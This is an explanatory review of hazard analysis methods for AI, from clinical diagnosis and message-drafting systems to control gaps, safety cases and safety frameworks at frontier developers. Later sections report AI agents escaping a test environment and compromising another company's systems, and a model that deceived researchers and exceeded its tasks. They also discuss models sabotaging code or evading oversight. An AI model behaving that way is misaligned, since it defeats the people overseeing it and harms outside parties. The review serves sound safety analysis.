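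In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) studied software that examines medical images and suggests a diagnosis. They concentrated on how clinicians use the software's suggestions and explanations, and left out problems caused by bad data or faulty algorithms. They started with five control actions and derived 12 unsafe control actions, 22 loss scenarios and six design guidelines. For example, the software should show how reliable it is, let clinicians ask for more explanation and discourage them from trusting it too much or too little.

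They also built a prototype that warns clinicians when different methods of explaining a diagnosis disagree. Two of these methods highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the diagnosis. To measure agreement, the researchers divided the area that both methods highlighted by the total area that either one highlighted. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and they treated 0.4 or less as a sign of risk.

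On 40 images of moles and melanomas, the average score was only 0.13, with a variance of 0.01. Whatever the distribution, these figures imply that more than four-fifths of the images scored below 0.4. Clinicians would see the warning so often that they would probably learn to ignore it. Hagiwara and colleagues illustrate the warning with an unusual mole that scored 0.363, nearly three times the average, so the two methods agreed unusually well on it. A second pair of methods, based on visual concepts, agreed more closely and might produce a more useful warning. The researchers plan to test the prototype's usability later.

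### From a wrong output to an injured patient

The teams in both medical studies set narrow boundaries. Hindmarsh and colleagues treated the manufacturer's software as a black box and left out regulators and the wider hospital. The SOTEC framework covers more of these areas by sorting sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural categories. Epistemic risks come from how people learn, or fail to learn, about a system.

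Carl Macrae, who studies risk at the University of Nottingham, developed SOTEC from 48 public reports on a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, adapted it to health care using 40 interviews with 35 people in England. Seventeen were regulators or worked on national standards and policy. The others included clinicians, managers and people from companies that make medical AI. The table gives one of his patterns for each source of risk, with an invented example from the illustrative hospital:

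| Source of risk | Pattern | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Failures spread quickly, with few chances to intervene | The supplier's service stops, and managers have already assigned clinicians to other work |
| Organisational | People who supervise automation get too little support | Clinicians learn how to use the screen but not how to check a draft |
| Technological | Technical features hide a hazard | A draft with no warning looks safe, but the filter checks only doses |
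| Epistemic | Work outpaces the capacity to learn from it | Specialists are still studying March's errors when May's model arrives |
| Cultural | Attention goes to a narrow public measure | The hospital advertises replies within an hour and measures little else |

Macrae pairs each pattern with a source of resilience. One is testing AI where its mistakes cannot reach the public. For instance, software can read medical scans as a "ghost" reader while staff compare its results with their own before anyone relies on it. The hospital could similarly have the next model write drafts that nobody sends while the old model stays in use.

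The original framework, which was based on one car crash, did not include biased data. Interviewees saw this as a major concern in medicine, so Macrae added a category for it. The new version may have similar gaps for language models, because the interviews ended in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The framework is best used as a checklist, since interviews show what well-informed people worry about but not how often those things happen.

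In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) suggest following a single weakness through five stages: the data or design, what the AI does, how people respond, the care the patient receives and any resulting harm. At each stage, a health care organisation would assign someone to monitor particular measures, set limits in advance and decide what to do if the AI system exceeds them.

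The hospital's count of messages that mention diagnoses missing from the clinical notes would cover the first stage for false diagnoses from patients' chatbots. Staff could then check how many drafts rely on those diagnoses, how many of those drafts clinicians approve, what treatment follows and whether it injures anyone. If only the first count rises, the later safeguards are probably working, but the hospital has less protection if one of them fails.

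Studies of a language model that advised clinicians in Kenya show why the stages need separate measurements. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 1,469 patient visits to 16 clinics, in which reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8 per cent. Sixty-seven of these recommendations appeared in the final records. In 118 visits, an existing risk to the patient was fully mitigated. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm that the investigators attributed to the system.

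A hospital might have rejected the system if it had counted only harmful recommendations. More than half of those recommendations reached patients' records, which a hospital might have missed if it had looked only at the trial. The trial's result is reassuring but does not prove that the risks were equal, and some injuries take longer than 14 days to appear.

The same review casts doubt on explanations as a safeguard, which are an important part of Hagiwara and colleagues' design. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, advice from a deliberately biased AI model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted parts of the image did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their five-stage process in use.

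### What a team would have found anyway

None of these studies shows directly whether the methods find more hazards than an unaided team would, because none had a second team list hazards for the same system without a method. The radiotherapy study comes closest. Staff who already used the machine judged 61 scenarios worth pursuing, partly because existing checks did not seem to cover them. But recent experience influenced their ratings, so they may already have known about some of the problems.

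A hospital could test, with little extra work, whether the analysis finds hazards that its staff would otherwise miss. Before the analysis, several clinicians and managers would spend an afternoon listing every hazard they could think of, and someone outside the project would keep the list. After the analysis, the hospital would count the hazards not on the list that it considered serious enough to act on. This count would be a better measure than the total number of scenarios.

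There is more evidence on how structured methods compare, but much of it comes from people who developed or adapted them, as do the comparisons in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*. Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with failure modes analysis on text-to-image models while developing PHASE. They concluded that STPA was better at finding hazards that come from a product's context, including how a company organises its development work. STPA also came first in tests by Hulme, McCormack and their colleagues, but the results offered only limited support for it.

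Different analysts may also produce very different results with the same method. Hindmarsh and colleagues wrote about 5.5 loss scenarios per unsafe control action, and Hagiwara and colleagues wrote 1.8. The teams analysed different systems, so the gap does not directly measure disagreement, but part of it probably reflects how finely each team divided its scenarios. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing their study directly with earlier STPA studies of radiotherapy, because those analysts drew their control structures differently.

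Teams also disagree about what counts as a hazard. Hagiwara and colleagues list a clinician's over-reliance on the software as a hazard, while Leveson and Thomas would treat it as a possible cause of one. Both teams might recommend the same safeguard, but simply comparing their hazard lists would show no agreement on this point. A fair test would have several teams analyse the same system, and would compare the dangerous situations they found and the changes they recommended.

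Until such tests are common, combining several analysts' lists is a sensible precaution. Doing so helped in Dallat and colleagues' test of Net-HARMS. Rismani and colleagues recommend choosing analysts with different backgrounds.

### Hours, dollars and updates

Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for an analysis like theirs. The time they spent is a poor guide because they were still learning the method and its software. At 40 hours a week, one analyst at the example hospital would need five to six weeks, about as long as each model stays in use. Four people working full time could finish in under two weeks.

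Updates should take much less time. When the radiotherapy team revised its control structure, it had to change only the parts connected to the revision, and those often needed little change. The team suggests checking the structure once a year and then reviewing the scenarios. That might suit a radiotherapy machine, but the hospital would use eight or nine models in a year. It could still check the structure once a year but, before each model replacement, review the scenarios that depend on the model's behaviour.

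Google has tried STPA on its own software. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Falzone and Thomas described a pilot in 2021 in which two engineers worked part time for five months on the reliability of a service. Given the defects they found, an analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

If both engineers spent half their time on the pilot, it took nearly 900 hours. That could be worthwhile for a company whose outages affect millions of people. But the estimate of four incidents depends on judging what engineers would have done with a warning they never received. If the analysts already knew about the incidents, they may also have found the relevant defects more easily. The result is about service interruptions, and injuries may be harder or easier to prevent.

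Google began training its staff in STPA that year with a class of 40. Software engineers found examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interesting but could not see how they applied to a system made only of software, so Google developed its own course. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two Google engineers discuss adapting the method to be more practical for commercial software. Google's continued investment suggests that its engineers find STPA useful, but it doesn't show how many outages the method has prevented.

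Language models could do some of the work faster. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards across 20 stakeholder groups. The model could go through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. It then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising.

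Reading the output takes longer. At two minutes per hazard, a person would need about 39 hours to review all 1,159. Some entries also fit Leveson and Thomas's definition poorly. For example, the lack of a central dashboard is a missing control, which would lead to harm only through some more specific problem. Another entry, that the chatbot might recommend trails in dangerous conditions or in ecologically sensitive areas, surprised the researchers. But they chose three other hazards for further work: poor personalisation, poor monitoring and no way for users to withdraw consent. The researchers still decided what to pursue, and that decision arguably mattered more than the length of the list.

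The later steps were more productive. The researchers had planned a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. Using the model, they realised that nothing in their plan ensured that anyone would check the dashboard regularly or keep responding to alerts. In another scenario, which resembles the situation at the illustrative hospital, data scientists trust the improvements in a new model and install it without testing how it works with the rest of the system.

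Safety specialists have been less impressed by language models' unaided work. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT and other models to do parts of a product risk assessment, including failure modes analysis, and had experts judge the results. According to Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, the experts found the output inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic. Collier and colleagues still thought the models could provide first ideas for experts to criticise and improve.

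Hong and colleagues did not measure an error rate, and Bier and colleagues' summary gives none for the experts' review. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so these results probably underestimate what a language model could now do. A hospital would need to know what share of real hazards the model misses and what share of the hazards it lists are not credible. The hospital could estimate the first by giving the model descriptions of systems as they were before known accidents and checking whether the model identifies the causes. The accidents would have to be unpublished, because the model might have been trained on published investigation reports.

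### Comparing the harm

The most important missing evidence is a study that follows deployments with and without a hazard analysis and compares the harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that identified 77 frameworks for governing AI in health care organisations, many with limited practical use. They conclude that there is still little evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients.

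Researchers could run such a study by giving many hospitals the same drafting system and choosing half at random to do a hazard analysis first. They would have to assign whole hospitals, since clinicians in one hospital share software and procedures. The Kenyan trial shows that large randomised trials of clinical AI are feasible, though it tested the AI system, not a hazard analysis method.

Suppose that, without an analysis, 1 reply in 1,000 harms a patient, and that an analysis halves the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 47,000 replies in each group. If each hospital produced 10,000 replies over the life of one model, each group would need five hospitals, and in practice more, because hospitals differ in their patients and staff. If serious injuries happened only once in 100,000 replies, each group would need about 4.7 million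 replies. The researchers could instead count dangerous errors in approved replies, which are more common than injuries, and check separately how often such errors lead to injury.

The hospitals' own reports would not be a reliable measure of safety, because a hospital that has just analysed its hazards will probably look harder for harm and find more of it. It could then appear more dangerous even if it had become safer. Reviewers who did not know which hospitals had done the analysis would have to examine a random sample of replies and patients' records from every hospital.

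The trial should also last through several model updates, because an analysis that helps with the first model might be out of date by the third. If hospitals were unwilling to go without an analysis for that long, they could all eventually do one, and the researchers could draw lots to decide when each began.

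## What do these methods show about the companies that build frontier AI?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, may use a new model for their own work before the illustrative hospital installs it. Their models write code, run experiments and change internal systems, and some of that code tests and oversees the models themselves. A bad change at the developer could therefore weaken the safeguards on every later model, whereas a mistake in one of the hospital's draft replies harms one patient.

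Safety engineers have only begun to study these companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that people have applied little of the large literature on hazard analysis and system safety engineering to frontier AI. Most of those who have tried to apply it work outside the companies and rely on what developers publish.

### What counts as losing control

People use "loss of control" for very different events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects some of the definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the term to any risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, reserves it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain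 it. Some writers imagine an AI suddenly escaping from a laboratory, while others imagine society slowly coming to depend on AI.

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to connect these ideas. Leveson's theory treats every accident as a failure of control, so the analyst can ask how AI could weaken each part of an ordinary control loop: the controller's decision rules, its model of the process, the process itself, the means of carrying out commands, the feedback, and the delays. AI can also appear in two places in the loop, either as the system that people control or as the controller of something else.

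In the illustrative hospital, clinicians could lose control of the drafts because they approve any draft that starts well, because their beliefs about the model's mistakes are outdated, or because reports of harm arrive months late. Barrett and colleagues would call this passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A hospital that watched only for active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human oversight, would miss the passive kind.

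The scheme covers only a simple control loop in everyday operation. Barrett and colleagues leave four kinds of system for later work: those with several AI agents, those that change their own training, those with no single controller, and those whose controllers combine people and AI. A frontier developer may have all four. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They say it is an open question whether the scheme would apply to AI far more capable than today's, and they leave aside whether a developer should build or release a given model. For now the scheme is best seen as a set of prompts for analysts, and there is no evidence yet on how many hazards it helps them find.

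### A company assembled from public documents

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a frontier developer whose AI agent writes code for the company itself. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, testing or release process in time to prevent serious harm.

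The developer is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, those companies' reports on particular models, and the law. A safety framework is a developer's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. The researchers assumed that the developer already had security controls, monitoring, human review of code, restrictions on what the agent could do, and a way to report incidents. They then applied STECA, STPA and FRAM in parallel to look for serious risks that would remain.

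Analysts use STECA to look for gaps in the written concept of a system. No frontier developer publishes such a concept, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources and turned it into a table of 21 control relationships. Each row gives a controller, its control action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. The 15 controllers are five AI systems, four automatic security measures and six people or teams. Where the sources did not specify something the concept needed, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing.

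They found about 50 problems of completeness or consistency. The sources describe everyday enforcement in some detail, and most of the questions there are about capacity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code the agent writes. The sources have much less about who sets policy and coordinates the controls. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use;
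- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing quarterly summaries of that risk;
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a weaker but trusted one, if confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The second and fourth are legal duties in California. The law places them on the company, which can comply without telling the public which employee is responsible. Outsiders then cannot check whether that employee has the information or the authority to do the job.

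The sources also do not identify who writes the rules that the automatic controls enforce. They describe limits on the agent's access, the commands it may run and the environment it works in, along with tests for dangerous changes to code. Reviewers check each code change separately, so nobody is clearly responsible for noticing the combined effect of many small exceptions. The hospital could have the same problem if different managers let its model read old messages, then laboratory results, then relatives' files, each for a good reason.

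Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance in authority. A senior safety officer may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody is named who can then narrow that use. However, their table also lists decisions by which the safety officer can restrict how widely the company deploys a model. The clearest gap is therefore that nobody is named to withdraw or restrict a model already in use when confidence in it falls. The table also shows no feedback to the safety officer on decisions to allow use or to restrict deployment.

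None of this proves that a real developer lacks these controls. As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, a company may have a capable person in each role and have published nothing about it. They planned a second pass to compare the requirements with research, whistleblowers' accounts and journalism, marking each requirement as supported, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" becomes a specific question for the developer. These questions may be the most practical product of the analysis, because a developer can answer "Who can withdraw this model, and what would they need to see first?" much more easily than "Is your company safe?" The hospital in the example could ask its supplier the same question.

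A composite can also make the industry look better than it is. The composite includes a senior safety officer because Anthropic describes one, but most developers' frameworks do not mention such a post.

### When safeguards lag behind the model

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to identify eight hazards and examined one in detail, in which the safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. The corresponding constraint requires safeguards to always be adequate for the model's actual abilities. If prevention fails, a second constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing safeguards can cover.

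The second constraint is harder to meet because someone must measure both the model and the safeguards and act on the difference. Tests of the model's abilities provide only half of that information, so a model could pass all of them and still be too fast for the people who supervise it.

In one unsafe control action, the safety team orders the company's systems to stop an AI agent after the agent has done damage. The team might have recognised the danger promptly but lost time getting approval, or a warning from elsewhere in the company might have reached the team late. In either case, nobody made a wrong decision and no component broke.

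FRAM, which traces how ordinary variations in work combine, suggested four ways good safeguards could decay. The first is correlated drift. The same policies govern the engineers, the agent, code review and monitoring, so pressure to work faster can loosen all four together. In an invented example, if four independent safeguards each miss one problem in ten, all four will miss the same problem once in 10,000. If each safeguard's miss rate doubled to one in five, all four would miss 16 problems in 10,000, which is 16 times as many.

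The second hazard is a sudden mismatch when the company replaces the model but keeps safeguards designed for the old one. The hospital's clinicians faced the same hazard when they kept checking for mistakes the new model no longer made. Inside a developer, the mismatch can arise even earlier, if employees start using a model before the company has finished testing it.

The other two concern the independence of the checks. As the agent writes more of the company's code, tests and documentation, its habits become part of the standard for judging its later work. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with its code also tends to confirm the explanation and may not assess the code independently. This can happen even to careful reviewers who aren't rushed.

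These patterns are plausible, but FRAM is meant to describe work as people actually do it, and Carlucci and colleagues had only published descriptions to work from. The method also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their jobs, so it does not cover an AI system that deliberately works against its safeguards. The researchers discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They used language models to suggest many of the scenarios and patterns, and advise treating the results as a list of candidates. They did not rank the candidates, because that would need incident records and other data that only developers have.

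They recommend that developers regularly report figures such as the volume of AI-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The public would see only summary figures, and an auditor would see the details in confidence. A safety framework can stay the same for a year while all of these figures get worse, so reporting them would provide missing information even if some of the four patterns turned out to be rare.

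### What developers have promised

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is one of two laws that now refer to safety frameworks. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal use of models as well as their products. They must assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and summarise those risks every quarter. They must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and protect employees who raise safety concerns.

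The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. California, by contrast, requires companies to make their frameworks public.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This may discourage precise promises, because "we will test every model each month" is much easier to break than "we may test models as appropriate."

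The promises are often of the second kind, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

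The scores were especially low for hazards that nobody has yet identified:

| What the framework should contain | Scores of the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| A process for discovering unknown kinds of risk | All scored 10% or less |
| A process for finding new risks after release | Nine scored 10% or less; Meta and Cohere scored 50% |
| A way to add new risks to the company's risk models | Ten scored 10% or less; Meta scored 75% |
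| A senior executive responsible for risk | Eight scored 0%; Anthropic scored 75% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Seven scored 0%; Microsoft scored 50% |

Most of the frameworks cover two to four fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This resembles a hazard analysis that nobody updates. Meta's framework was the most developed exception. In it, the company described workshops to identify new threats and promised new tests for any it found, but the process applied only when a model could help someone carry out a threat from start to finish. A model that helped with half of the steps might not prompt a review, although its successor could help with the rest.

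Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a company's score could depend more on the length of its document than on how careful it was. They note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the report its framework had promised. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, and the researchers work for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The evidence about unidentified risks is still fairly strong, because almost every company scored near zero on this and small differences of judgement would not change that.

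### An outside review of one safety case

A safety case shows a developer's reasoning in more detail than a framework does. Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the skills to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. It was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for up to four months. If the reviewers had started on the day of publication, DeepMind could have used their findings for only the last month of that period.

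DeepMind's safety case considers how a model could do harm inside the company by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The reviewers thought this a useful start, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the case describes these three dangers in a narrative, without a hazard log (a maintained record of each hazard, its causes, its controls and who is responsible for them). The reviewers saw no sign that DeepMind had used a recognised method of hazard analysis, and no argument that these were the only dangers that mattered. DeepMind also did not define "severe harm", or explain which employees would use the model and under what supervision.

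The reviewers did their own search and found another kind of danger. A model in use today, or employees' growing reliance on it, could gradually weaken the company's defences, and a later model could then cause harm. Tests of today's model would not reveal this danger, because that model might never do anything seriously harmful itself.

They also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, bad software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because the reviewers defined severe economic harm as more than $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both were accidents, but they show that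 a single change accepted through normal channels, with nothing hidden, can do enormous damage before anyone can reverse it.

The reviewers saw only published material, so the missing records may exist inside DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research. If it was research, the lack of a hazard log matters much less. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said the argument's gaps reflected the state of the whole field. Developers that publish no safety case avoid such criticism, so the review is a poor basis for ranking DeepMind against its competitors.

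The studies in this field are less independent than they look. Sean Fillingham worked on the composite developer, the loss-of-control scheme and the DeepMind review, and people from SaferAI were involved in the framework scores, the composite developer and the review. The researchers use different methods and explain their reasoning, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. A developer could settle many of the open questions by letting an unconnected team apply STPA with full access.

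### Do AI companies drift?

Even a complete set of controls can weaken over time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same drift that preceded earlier disasters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalised deviance by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but by then those who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

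Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in such cases and argue that each is present in AI companies:

- **Production pressure.** Companies compete to release models first, so safety work looks like a source of delay.
- **False assurance from past success.** People treat a model's uneventful release as evidence that the next, more capable model will also be safe.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and executives work separately, and warnings do not reach the people who decide.
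- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Developers write and run many of the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

Their main example of the fourth is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American aviation regulator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that Boeing had cited the software's success in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. An AI company could make the same mistake by citing one model's record as evidence that its successor is safe.

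Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, although they reject much of the concern about hypothetical future AI and concentrate on systems already in use. One example is an American health care model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias. The two groups of researchers disagree about which harms deserve attention, but both blame incentives, poor communication and excessive trust in tests of the model alone.

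The historical argument starts from disasters, as Rasmussen's did, and so has the same weakness. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose their three cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The review covered research on normalised deviance, so it provides little evidence about organisations where nobody looked for it.

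The evidence from AI companies is ambiguous too. Safety researchers have resigned and complained that their employers put products first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI published a report on the incident the following month, which suggests that it wasn't completely secretive. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI companies employ many safety researchers and discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but they argue that awareness doesn't help much if the incentives and the lines of authority stay the same.

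These methods suggest a way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting. Revisions to its safety framework that follow new safety findings and make its limits stronger or more exact would point to learning, while revisions that follow competitors' releases and loosen the limits would point to drift.

Some revisions do look like drift. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. For example, xAI's draft framework set specific limits on its models' abilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, removed them. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. Frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic also let the company consider what competitors have already released when deciding how strict its safeguards must be. The rationale is that one company's restraint prevents little harm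 if the same ability is available elsewhere. But if every company follows this reasoning, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

### Two decisions to hold back

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. One would not expect this decision from the drift argument. Citing The Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

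OpenAI found a fault and cancelled a product that people expected to be a major improvement, whereas managers at NASA had come to treat a known fault as acceptable. OpenAI's decision followed a safety finding rather than a competitor's move, as Barkett and colleagues would expect of a company that is learning. It came two months after the agents' escape, but the timing does not show that the escape led to the cancellation.

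The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so commercial and safety considerations favoured the same decision. A better test would be whether a company would hold back a model that customers would love and that failed only an evaluation for a rare, catastrophic danger. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know whether the successor met the same standard and how many earlier models were sold despite missing one.

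Anthropic's decision is harder to explain by product quality. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable.

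The 14-day wait could reduce the hazard of safeguards lagging behind the model. If Anthropic needed ten days to adapt its safeguards to a new model, they would be ready before capabilities research began, but if it needed 30, researchers would work with outdated safeguards for 16 days unless the company extended the wait. The announced rule concerns capabilities research, so its value also depends on what other employees may do with the model during those two weeks.

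Both decisions show that someone at each company can hold a model back, regardless of what the public documents leave out. But the decisions do not address the clearest gap that Carlucci and colleagues found, which concerns a model already in use. Engineers rely on such a model every day, so withdrawing it would interrupt their work. The companies also made both decisions voluntarily and could reverse them.

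Anthropic's experiment could provide better evidence about drift if the company published the dates when it finished each model and began using it for capabilities research. Anyone could then check whether the wait stayed at 14 days in the weeks after a competitor released a stronger model.
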